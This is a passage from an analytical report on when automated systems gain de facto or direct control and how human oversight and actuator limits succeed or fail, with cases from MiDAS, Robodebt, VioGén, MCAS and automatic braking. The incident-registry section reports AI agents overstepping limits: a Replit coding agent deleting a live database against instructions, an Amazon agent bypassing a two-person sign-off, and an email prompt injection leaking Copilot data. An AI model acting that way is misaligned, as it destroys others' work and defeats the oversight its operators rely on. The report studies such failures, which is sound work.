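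A person made the final decision to fire at the Tornado. The computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew believed they were under attack. Britain's Ministry of Defence found several causes, including overly broad classification rules and a probable fault in the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly. The crew's training had also focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

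The F/A-18 case may not have involved a human decision to fire. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, recounts that the computer reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, and an officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready. The crew meant only to prepare for a shot, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

In 2005 the Pentagon's Defense Science Board reported that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software. The board added that about 41,000 allied flights and 60 Patriot deployments had created millions of opportunities for a mistake. With that many opportunities, even a very rare error becomes likely. The board also blamed the identification equipment and poor communication between units, so it is hard to say how much of the fault lay with the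 crews' reliance on the computer.

Lavender, an Israeli military system, is much more disputed. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the person was male. They also said the army had approved this use of the system after a sample suggested it was right about 90% of the time.

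The Israeli military denies using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and says analysts must examine each target independently.

The records that could settle this are not public. If the officers' figures are right, reviewing all 37,000 people at 20 seconds each would have taken about 206 hours, and around 3,700 of them would have been marked by mistake. Checking that a target was male could catch only the mistakes that involved women. The strikes allegedly killed people whom the system had wrongly marked, as well as relatives and neighbours, because many of them hit family homes.

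### How advice turns into control

Most of these cases have more to do with how an organisation arranges the work than with any one reviewer's psychology. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a study of Polish job centres, identifies four kinds of influence on human oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Training reviewers or redesigning their screens does little to change policy or organisation.

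The number of cases can limit how much review each one gets. Cigna's internal targets in early 2022 allowed four minutes for a prior authorisation, a request for approval before treatment, according to a later ProPublica article reposted by the doctors' group PNHP. A former company doctor said her colleagues couldn't review such requests well in that time. Spending even four minutes on each of the 300,000 rejected claims would have taken 20,000 hours, or about two months' work for 60 full-time doctors. In Spain, a police commander in Seville told The New York Times that his teams get about 20 new cases a day, and a police union said that in some places one officer looks after more than 100 victims.

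Defaults matter because a busy reviewer will often do nothing. In VioGén, doing nothing leaves the grade and its measures in place. If the officer had to choose the protection before seeing the grade, doing nothing would leave the case undecided, and someone would have to deal with it.

Organisations also tend to ask for reasons only when someone disagrees. A Spanish officer needs evidence from outside the form to raise a grade but needs nothing to accept the grade. At the Allegheny hotline, workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory investigation, but not to begin one. Suppose a clerk takes four minutes to accept a recommendation and 20 minutes to reject one and write down why. A clerk who rejects one case in 20 needs 20% more time than a colleague who accepts everything. A manager who looks only at speed will prefer the colleague.

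Targets can make this worse, because a goal of staying within 1% of a projection turns the projection into an instruction. Payment can have a similar effect without any explicit target. In January 2026, Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, began a trial called WISeR in six states, in which private companies use AI to help screen requests for certain treatments. Only a clinician can refuse a request, but the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for quality, so they have a reason to want their clinicians to refuse the requests the software flags. Blame also pushes people to follow the software. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher, told The New York Times that people credit such a system when it works but blame the person who was supposed to monitor it when it fails.

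People lose skills they stop using. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who worked on VioGén, said that police investigations used to rely on the individual officer's experience but are now organised and guided by the program. This probably helps an inexperienced officer on a night shift. But an officer who has only worked with the program's grades may have no independent opinion to compare them with. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with the US Army on the Patriot, raised a similar concern about crews who mostly monitor the automation and get little practice in judging what is on the radar.

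Finally, other people and other software may use a score directly. Eticas reports that VioGén activates protection measures automatically and attaches warnings to the police file in some cases, for judges and prosecutors to read. A judge may take the grade as the considered opinion of the police, while the officer assumes that the judge will check it. The score passes through two reviews without anyone having reviewed it. (The EU's highest court has ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as making the decision.)

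### Handing over control on purpose

An organisation can also give a system control deliberately. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI company, reported that using machine learning to recommend settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. But operators found that checking and carrying out the recommendations took too much effort.

In 2018 DeepMind announced a version that controls the equipment itself. Every five minutes the system reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different settings would affect energy use, and chooses the best settings that meet its safety constraints. The data centre's own control system checks these settings against limits set by the operators before applying them. By DeepMind's own figures, savings were about 12% at first and rose to around 30% within months as the system collected more data.

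The cooling system has more formal authority than VioGén, PxDx or nH Predict, but its owner knew when that authority changed and prepared for it. The operators set narrower limits than they needed to and could still take back control. An advisory system that makes the decisions in practice can influence the outcome nearly as much, with only the safeguards that seemed adequate for giving advice.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argues that competition will push organisations towards direct control. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), he uses "tool AI" for systems that only provide information and "agent AI" for systems that act. He argues that having a person approve every output is slow and expensive, so companies that remove that person will do better than those that don't. He also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can learn which data to collect,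 which experiments to run and how much computation to use on a difficult problem. If so, an agent could also give better advice than a tool.

The argument about intelligence supports autonomy inside the computer more than it supports direct control. The spillway program could choose which sensor to read next, or run a longer simulation before a storm, without being able to move the gate. An owner could get much of the benefit that Gwern describes and still leave control of the gate to the operator. Some learning requires control of real equipment, though, and part of DeepMind's improvement may have come from such learning.

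The economic argument depends on the number of decisions and on who pays for mistakes. The cooling system makes 288 decisions a day, most of them small. A dam may need only a few important gate decisions a year, and ten minutes of an operator's time costs almost nothing compared with a flood. Liability and regulation can also make unattended control more expensive than review, but only if the owner bears the cost of errors, and much of the cost of a wrongly rejected claim falls on the patient.

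A legal requirement for human approval doesn't remove the competitive pressure, and may only turn it into pressure to shorten the review. Cigna kept a doctor's signature on every rejection but cut the time spent on each to 1.2 seconds. Gwern's prediction can therefore come true in practice while the official arrangement stays the same. Poland's withdrawal of its profiling system shows that authority can move back to people, but it is a weak test of his argument because job centres have no competitors.

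### Measuring de facto control

The most useful measure is the override rate split by whether the recommendation was right. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that reviewers reject, and *f* the share of correct ones that they reject. The overall override rate is then

*r* = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*

Since *f* can't be negative, *c* can't be more than *r*/*e*. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of Poland's profiles were wrong. Clerks who changed 1% of profiles would have caught at most a tenth of the errors, even if every change was right. With the same error rate, officers who changed 5% would have caught at most half. If *c* and *f* are equal, reviewers pick out errors no better than someone rejecting cases at random.

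Organisations often don't know which recommendations were wrong. Waiting to see what happens can mislead them, because the decision affects the outcome. If police protection keeps a woman safe, her high risk grade may look like a mistake. It is better to have experienced people judge a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendation. The organisation can also insert test cases with known errors, provided nobody acts on them.

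The time reviewers spend on each case is easier to record. It should be compared with the time needed to read the evidence, which will differ between a dam and an insurance claim. The organisation should look at the whole distribution, because an average may hide a problem if reviewers spend an hour on a few cases and a second on the rest.

| What to measure | What suggests de facto control |
|---|---|
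| Rejections of wrong and of correct recommendations | The two rates are about the same |
| Time per case | Reviewers take less time than they would need to read the evidence |
| Whether reviewers open the evidence | They usually decide without it |
| Work needed to accept or reject | Only rejection requires a reason or permission |
| Outcomes on either side of a cut-off | Nearly identical cases get very different treatment |
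| What happens when the system is offline | Staff can't make the decision |

Comparing cases just above and just below a cut-off works even if nobody knows which recommendations were right. In an earlier version of VioGén, a score of 21.8 meant low risk and 21.9 meant medium risk. Women with those scores would have been in almost the same danger. If officers were judging for themselves, the two groups should have received similar protection on average, and a large difference would show that the grade was determining the level of protection. VioGén's compulsory measures make such a difference almost certain.

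Regulators and researchers usually express these concerns as conditions for good oversight. *TechDispatch 2/2025* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), covers automated decisions in areas such as health care and public administration. *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, lists the EDPS's conditions, which include access to the relevant information and the authority to override a decision without fear of repercussions. Wagner et al. (2025) also ask what options the reviewer has, whether there is enough time, and who is liable. An organization can claim in a written policy to meet all of these conditions, so the measurements are needed to check the claim.

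Green (2022) argues that human oversight often lets agencies and software suppliers avoid responsibility for harm. He would require an agency to show evidence that its proposed oversight works before adopting an algorithm, and to submit that evidence for democratic approval. Overall override rates would be poor evidence, because an agency could raise them by telling staff to reject one recommendation in ten.

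## What happens when the same task is done with and without a human step?

The cleanest way to measure the value of a human step would be to install the same program at many sites and randomly choose which ones keep a person between its output and the effect. Organisations rarely do this. They usually change the rules, equipment or workload when they add or remove the person, so a before-and-after comparison measures all of these changes together.

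A few cases still come close enough to this comparison to be useful, and their results differ. Two benefits agencies did a great deal of harm when they removed the human step from their decisions, but cars and aircraft became safer when a computer could act without waiting for the driver or pilot.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. The agency wanted software that could decide as many parts of a claim as possible without staff, according to Justia's summary of the court ruling in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

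MiDAS was a simple program. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling in the same dispute by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" and explains its rules. The program compared the wages that employers reported with the benefits that people claimed, and if they didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. It recorded a finding of fraud against anyone who failed to answer within 10 days online or 14 days on paper. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant indicated that the mistake was unintentional. The program could not assess intent, even though its fraud findings accused people of deliberate deception.

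MiDAS also had authority over money. It sent out the finding and a demand for repayment, with a penalty of two to four times the overpaid benefits. If the person neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, it started intercepting their tax refunds, and the agency could then take money from their wages. One claimant received a bill for $34,475, of which $28,380 was penalty.

The program referred some cases to an investigator and handled the rest without staff, which makes a comparison possible. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of a review of all the findings that people hadn't already appealed.

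| Who handled the case | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

News reports often gave 93% as the error rate for the program alone. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported it under a headline about the state's fraud findings in general, though the review had covered only some of the 53,633 cases. Associated Press (2017) put the number reviewed at 22,427. If all of these were among the 40,195 cases in the final review, reviewers must have reversed only about 75% of the rest to reach 85% overall. The 93% shouldn't be compared with the 44%, because it comes from an earlier, partial count.

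Even with the right pair of figures, the gap of 41 percentage points probably overstates what the investigators contributed. The agency doesn't explain why some cases went to an investigator and others didn't. If investigators mostly saw people who had answered the questionnaire, they started with better evidence than the program, whose own cases included many people who had never replied.

It is also unclear how much the investigators did. The court notes that staff could make fraud findings using the same decision rules as the program. In one plaintiff's case, staff had opened the file, and a witness for the agency attributed the findings to an examiner. But according to the record, the program had moved the case through its final stages within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. If the agency's witness could mistake an automatic finding for a human one, the two groups in the table may overlap.

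The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), shows why a human step could leave so many errors in place. It covers the first 14,454 cases with some staff involvement, of which reviewers reversed 47.5%. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who worked for the first six weeks of a quarter, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have been earning while claiming. An investigator who applied the same averaging would reach the same wrong answer. Reversals for other reasons made up about 13% of the 14,454 cases.

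So the rule did more damage than the lack of a reviewer, at least in this group. The dam operator had a similar problem when checking the program's command against the same faulty sensor the program used, but here the shared fault was a policy.

(A reversal doesn't always mean that the person owed nothing. In most of the cases that reviewers reversed, the agency said, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to deceive anyone. The US Department of Labor had also disallowed the averaging, so reviewers reversed those findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often didn't.)

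The agency had considered an approval step. CSG, a consulting company advising it, suggested that the program recommend a decision and an examiner review it. An examiner who disagreed would have had to send the case to a manager. CSG also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh. Examiners would have faced the same obstacle to disagreeing as workers at the Allegheny hotline, along with pressure to find fraud, so they probably wouldn't have caught most of the errors.

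### Automated debts in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme also compared benefit claims with reported earnings and averaged people's income. Unlike Michigan's records, its records show how much the old human step had limited the number of decisions.

*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes the process before and after automation. Since 2004 the Department of Human Services had compared the income people on benefits declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. This revealed about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff ranked them by risk and investigated roughly the top 20,000, because investigating the rest by hand would have cost too much.

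The department began moving this work online in July 2016. It expected to carry out about 783,000 interventions in the following year, 39 times as many as before, when staff investigated about 20,000 cases a year. By Christmas 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal.

Besides approving debts, staff could use legal powers to get wage records from an employer. The department stopped doing this under the new system, so people on benefits had to supply the records themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left several years earlier. If they didn't, the system filled the gaps with their average income over the period of employment.

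A simplified example shows how the average creates a debt. A shop employs a student for a full year of 26 fortnights, but the student works only in the first 13, earning A$1,000 in each. The student then claims benefits for the other 13 and truthfully declares no income. The employer reports A$13,000 for the year, which averages A$500 a fortnight. The system therefore treats the student as having A$500 of undeclared income in every fortnight of the claim.

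According to the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, staff had previously used averaging only in limited circumstances, often after the person agreed that it reflected their real income. The new scheme applied it automatically whenever the department had no other information that it accepted. The report lists the reduced role of compliance officers as a separate change. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the commissioner regarded the removal of human intervention as a key factor in what went wrong.

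Removing staff wasn't the only factor, but the order of events helps separate its effect from the others. For a year before the online system started, staff applied the new approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. Comparing that year's debts with the automated ones would come closer to isolating the effect of removing staff than any comparison with the older process, which used different methods on different cases.

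Glenn's assessment was fairly favourable. In about 20% of cases, the department raised no debt after the person made contact, a rate similar to that of the manual process. He was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the department had at the time. But this test is too easy to pass, because the problem was often that the department had no fortnightly earnings and used an average instead. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, and it ended in 2020. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

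Volume alone could account for much of the harm. If an agency makes *N* decisions a year and a share *e* of them are wrong, it makes *Ne* wrong decisions, so raising *N* from 20,000 to 783,000 multiplies the wrong decisions by about 39 even if *e* stays the same. In this case *e* probably rose too, because staff had been picking the discrepancies most likely to be real, and the new system also processed the rest.

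Under the old process, compliance officers could reach only about 20,000 people a year, even if they approved every mistaken debt. Their slowness limited the worst case however good or bad their judgement was, much as a slow motor limits how far the dam's gate can open before someone arrives. The limit was soft, since the department processed 100,000 cases by hand in the interim year. Nobody had planned the slowness as a safeguard, and the department treated it as an inefficiency, so it had no reason to set another limit when it removed the staff.

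The same applies in Michigan, where investigators applying a bad rule could have reached only as many people as they had time for. This limit may be the most dependable effect of a human step in routine office work, and error rates don't measure it.

For automated decisions, the Royal Commission recommended a clear way to seek review, plain explanations of how the process works, published rules that independent experts can examine, and possibly a body to audit such systems. It did not recommend that a person approve each decision. If the rules had been published, independent experts could have spotted the averaging problem before the first letter went out, whereas a compliance officer checking individual files might have taken the averaging for granted.

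### When there is no time to ask

A benefits agency can wait two weeks for an answer. A car approaching a stationary lorry can't, and this changes the comparison.

Many cars have a forward collision warning, which alerts the driver to an obstacle and leaves the braking to them. Others add automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. The warning is advisory, while the automatic braking is direct control, though limited to slowing the car.

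Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when its sensors detect a stationary vehicle 25 metres ahead. With firm braking, at 8 m/s², it needs about 12 metres to stop. If the computer brakes at once, the car stops about 13 metres short of the other vehicle. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react to a warning, the car covers almost 21 metres before it begins to slow, and hits the other vehicle at about 40 km/h. The driver does nothing wrong, but agreeing with the warning and acting on it takes longer than the time available.

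Crash records fit this reasoning. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, has found larger reductions in rear-end crashes for cars that warn and brake than for cars that only warn. These comparisons are also imperfect, because cars with automatic braking may have newer sensors and careful drivers may be more likely to pay for the feature. Most cars with automatic braking also warn the driver first, so the comparison is between advice alone and advice backed by direct control.

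Drivers have reported that cars with automatic braking brake hard with nothing in the way, and US regulators have investigated such complaints. A sudden stop on a motorway can cause the kind of crash the system is meant to prevent. A system that only warns the driver doesn't carry this risk, because it can't brake the car itself.

The trade can be written down. Let *D* be the number of dangerous situations, *w* the share that end in a crash when the car only warns, and *a* the share when it brakes. Let *F* be the number of false activations and *s* the share of those that cause a crash. Automatic braking leads to fewer crashes if

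*D*(*w* − *a*) > *Fs*

With invented figures of 1,000 dangerous situations, *w* at 40% and *a* at 20%, braking prevents 200 crashes. If there are also 5,000 false activations and 1% of them cause a crash, braking adds 50 crashes, for a net reduction of 150. Direct control still reduces crashes when false activations outnumber real emergencies by five to one, because most false activations do no harm. Most of MiDAS's fraud findings were also false, but each one carried a penalty.

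The case for direct control is even clearer when the person can't respond. Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in hard turns, or become disoriented and don't realise that they are diving. Earlier warning systems on the F-16 could alert a pilot to pull up, but this didn't help if the pilot had passed out. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can also override it.

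In 2016 the system recovered an F-16 whose student pilot had blacked out in a turn. This is stronger evidence than a single event usually is, because the aircraft was heading for the ground with its pilot unconscious and would almost certainly have crashed if the system had only given a warning. Comparing crash rates before and after 2014 is less informative, because training, missions and flying hours also change over the years.

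The designers made the system wait until almost the last moment so that it wouldn't interfere with deliberate low flying. Its authority is large because it moves the whole aircraft, but that authority lasts only a few seconds and applies only when the alternative is a crash. A mistaken recovery could still be dangerous if another aircraft were close by.

Collision avoidance on airliners has moved from advice towards control in stages. Most airliners carry a system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are on course to collide, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. For a long time this was strictly advice, because the pilots had to fly the manoeuvre themselves.

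On 1 July 2002 a Russian passenger jet and a cargo aircraft were converging over Überlingen, in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. Moments later their onboard collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb. They followed the controller and descended. The cargo crew also descended, following their own system's advice, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

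Here a crew rejected a correct recommendation, whereas much of this report concerns people who follow wrong ones. The crew's reason was reasonable, because a human controller was giving them the opposite order and the rules were not clear enough about which to obey. Reviewers who hesitate between two sources can choose the wrong one. The advice for each aircraft is also based on the assumption that the other crew won't do the opposite of what it was told.

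Afterwards, international rules explicitly required pilots to follow the system's advice even if a controller contradicted it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The equipment still did not move the aircraft's controls, but the rule change gave it more authority by putting its advice above a human controller's instruction.

Pilots are required to follow the collision-avoidance system's instructions, but radar recordings have shown them responding later or more gently than the system assumes, and occasionally manoeuvring in the wrong direction. Airbus has since introduced a function that lets the autopilot fly the advised climb or descent unless the pilots disconnect it. This should remove most of the delay. Collisions between airliners are too rare for crash statistics to confirm the improvement, so the evidence has to come from simulations and measured responses.

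All three systems act within seconds, on information the computer has at least as reliably as the person does, and each can make only a few kinds of movement. MiDAS and Robodebt had none of these advantages. Their agencies had days or weeks to decide, and claimants and employers had the missing facts. The human step could add a chance to ask for those facts, but the agencies cut back on asking.

### What incident databases show

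Individual cases don't show whether there is a general pattern. Researchers have begun to sort published AI failures by how independently the system acted, which might provide a larger and fairer test.

The most relevant attempt to answer this question is *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 records of failures and security weaknesses that came to light between 2022 and 2026. It divides the systems into assistants, approval-gated copilots, semi-autonomous systems and fully autonomous systems, which roughly resemble the OECD's four levels of autonomy. It also records whether anyone suffered harm or someone only demonstrated that harm was possible.

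Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took an action, the share with real harm was 8% for both assistants and approval-gated systems, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. At first glance, these results seem to strongly support the idea that authority determines harm.

However, the groups differ in how their cases became known. Some records describe attacks in the wild or failures with no attacker. These nearly always involve real harm, because the harm is what got them noticed. Other records come from security researchers who reported a weakness or staged a demonstration, and these rarely involve real harm. This table gives the number of records with real harm out of the total in each cell.

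| How it came to light | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in the wild | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Failure with no attacker | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Weakness reported by researchers | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |

Researchers had mostly tested assistants and approval-gated systems for problems in advance, while more than half of the records for fully autonomous systems describe actual failures. This difference largely explains the rise from 8% to 54%.

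Kumar and colleagues also standardised the figures by calculating what each group's share would be if all four had the same mix of sources. This removes the steep rise in the full catalogue, where the shares become 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, in order from assistants to fully autonomous systems.

The standardised figures don't show that authority makes no difference, because they rest on very few records of approval-gated systems, the group that matters most here. Applying the same weights to the table above gives these systems a share of 41%, all of it from two records, one in each of the top two rows. If the single attack in the wild had caused no harm, the share would have been 19%. Even the full catalogue has only three records in these two cells. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading the pattern as an effect of autonomy.

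More records wouldn't fully solve this. When a reviewer refuses a harmful action, there is usually no incident to report, so the successes of an approval step are missing from the registry. The registry's labels may also hide some of the failures. Each system is graded by the most independent action it took during the event, so an agent that got around its approval step could be placed in a more autonomous group.

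The label "assistant" is also a poor match for advice. One record in that group concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, which researchers showed could leak data after receiving a specially written email, even if the user never clicked on it. A system that can send data out has an actuator. Advice in the sense of this report is closer to the 36 records in the catalogue in which a person acted on an AI's output. Of these, 31 (86%) involved real harm, compared with 33% of the records in which the system acted. This shows that advisory systems can be involved in real harm, but not that advice is more dangerous than action, because people rarely report bad advice until someone has followed it and been harmed.

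Finally, the shares don't measure how bad the harm was. A record counts once whether it involved one person or thousands, and the registry has too little information on financial losses or reversibility to analyse either. The registry therefore can't be used to compare worst cases.

It also covers few narrow systems. Nearly all the records concern generative AI, such as the coding agent on the Replit platform that deleted a company's live database in July 2025 despite instructions to change nothing. The full catalogue includes 44 records of other autonomous machines, 43 of which involved real harm. But Kumar and colleagues exclude non-generative programs that decide eligibility, which rules out systems like MiDAS and Robodebt.

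A second catalogue has a similar gap. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure and found every kind at both low and high autonomy, though in different forms. The high-autonomy incidents included harm to people who had never used the system and actions that nobody could undo. In one, an Amazon coding agent bypassed a rule that two people must sign off on changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

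This fits the idea that authority affects how far harm spreads, but it doesn't show whether approval helps. Wang and colleagues count a system as highly autonomous if it leads the work and the user only approves its proposals, so their high-autonomy group includes both systems that need approval and systems with direct control. They chose broad groups because incident reports rarely describe approval requirements consistently. They also included only cases where something went wrong, so their figures can't show how often each arrangement fails.

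In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examines whether anyone stopped the system once harm had begun. Two language models coded 1,213 incidents and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was usually the legal or institutional power to order one for economic and social harms, and the technical means for physical harms and AI agents. MiDAS would fit the first description, since the agency could have switched off the automatic findings at any time but took almost two years to do it. The 80% is probably higher than the true rate of failure to intervene, because a system that someone stops quickly may never cause an incident worth reporting.

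All of these catalogues count incidents without recording how often the systems were used. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an incident count combines how much people use a system, how often it does harm per use, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. Suppose a directly controlled system runs 10 million times and harms someone once in 100,000 runs, while an approval-gated one runs 100,000 times and harms someone once in 10,000. If people report every case, the first produces 100 incidents and the second produces 10, although the second is ten times as likely to harm someone each time it is used. News-based databases are also more likely to record sudden, dramatic events, such as a crash, than slow and scattered ones, such as a few thousand incorrect letters about benefits.

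Mengesha and colleagues suggest starting with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. For the dam, the question might be how many accidental releases occur each year at dams where a program sets the gate. An owner would need separate answers for dams with and without an approval step, along with the number of commands and the size of the largest release. Car makers and insurers can come close to answering such a question because they know roughly how many cars have each system and how many of those cars crash. For most other narrow systems, nobody publishes the number of decisions, let alone how many of them a person had to approve.

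## How can direct control be limited?

An owner who lets a program drive an actuator without human approval can still limit how far the actuator moves, how fast, for how long, in which direction and how much it does in total. These limits depend on each other, and leaving one out can make the rest nearly worthless, as happened with flight software on the Boeing 737 MAX.

### How a small movement became a large one

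The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was conventional software with one narrow function. It worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If the wings met the air at too steep an angle, it pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It did this without the pilots' approval, and their manuals didn't explain the system.

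The 737 MAX's stabiliser can move through 17.1° in total, with only 4.2° on the nose-down side of level, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' account of the first of two crashes. Boeing first limited MCAS to moving the stabiliser by 0.6°. In March 2016, a year before the aircraft was approved, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5° so that MCAS could also work at lower speeds, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

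The 2.5° limit applied to each movement, starting from the stabiliser's current position. According to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, MCAS tilted the stabiliser repeatedly if a faulty sensor kept reporting a steep angle. The pilots countered with an electric switch on the control wheel, but releasing the switch reset MCAS and allowed it to tilt the stabiliser again five seconds later.

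Suppose the stabiliser starts level, MCAS moves it the full 2.5° each time, and the pilots bring it back by *p* degrees between movements. Just after the *n*th movement, it is

2.5*n* − *p*(*n* − 1)

degrees from level, until it reaches the end of its travel at 4.2°. If the pilots undo each movement completely, it never goes past 2.5°. If they bring it back by 2° each time, it reaches the end on the fifth movement. If they only tap the switch, it gets there on the second.

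On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In simulator tests after that crash, investigators found that two MCAS movements that the pilot did not counter made the control column too heavy to move. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, MCAS activated four times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board. Both aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings.

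### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing's hazard assessment covered only about a third of the 2.5° stabiliser movement that the final design allowed. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) reports that the engineers considered only a three-second activation, which moves the stabiliser by up to 0.81°. They didn't consider repeated activations caused by a fault.

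They also rated an unwanted activation as "major" rather than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Because of the lower rating, Boeing didn't test the full 2.5° or repeated activations in a simulator, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Those tests might have shown that the rating was too low.

The reset also depended on pilots using the switch until they had brought the stabiliser all the way back, which KNKT found Boeing expected them to do. The design is tolerable when *p* is 2.5°, but it quickly becomes dangerous when *p* is smaller.

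Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and respond within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds and found the result catastrophic. Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone told the regulator. At 0.81° every three seconds, a 2.5° movement takes about nine seconds, so a pilot who needs ten seconds to respond would start after it had finished.

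The pilots were supposed to recognise the problem as a runaway stabiliser, for which they had a procedure. But a faulty angle sensor also made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing hadn't evaluated how these alerts together would affect the pilots' choice of procedure.

The procedure could work. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with a third pilot in the cockpit. After three unwanted movements of the stabiliser, the captain used two switches to cut the power to its motor. He restored the power a few minutes later, the movements resumed, and he cut it again. The aircraft landed safely in Jakarta after about an hour and a half. However, he didn't report that he had used the switches, and the next crew took over an aircraft with the same fault.

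Boeing had considered repeated MCAS activations during development. In June 2016 a test pilot noticed MCAS working against his attempts to adjust the stabiliser. An engineer replied that he didn't think it was a safety issue, except that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input and over time find themselves in a large mistrim". Boeing later told the committee that its engineers and pilots had judged that a crew could manage repeated activations with familiar techniques.

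Boeing had also built an earlier, more restricted version of MCAS for a military refuelling aircraft. It moved the stabiliser only once per activation, had less power to push the nose down and used at least two sensors. Pilots could stop it by pulling back on the control column. On the 737 MAX, Boeing disabled that safeguard while MCAS was active, because the system was meant to push the nose down even when the pilot pulled back.

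After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to use both sensors and to act only once each time they detect a steep angle. MCAS also now stops while the pilots can still control the nose with the elevators, the movable surfaces behind the stabiliser. The FAA required that safe flight after a stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure, so the limits have to keep the aircraft safe until someone has time to respond.

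### What each limit leaves open

The same distinctions apply at the dam from earlier sections.

| Limit | Example at the dam | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The gate can't open beyond 2 m | A smaller opening while people are camping on the bank |
| Rate | The gate moves at 0.1 m a minute | A slow movement that nobody interrupts |
| Duration | The motor cuts out after five minutes | Repeated restarts |
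| Direction | The program may close the gate but not open it | Water over the top of the dam in a flood |
| Total | The program may release only a fixed volume in a day | A harmful release within that volume |

A limit on a gate's position holds no matter how many commands the system sends, but a limit on the size of each movement needs a second limit, on the number of movements or their total, because small movements can add up. MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, lacked an adequate second limit. Engineers can check whether a combination of limits is enough by calculating the reachable set, which contains every state the system could reach under those limits.

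Rate and duration limits mainly provide time to intervene. They help only if a person or device is ready to act and can stop or reverse the actuator.

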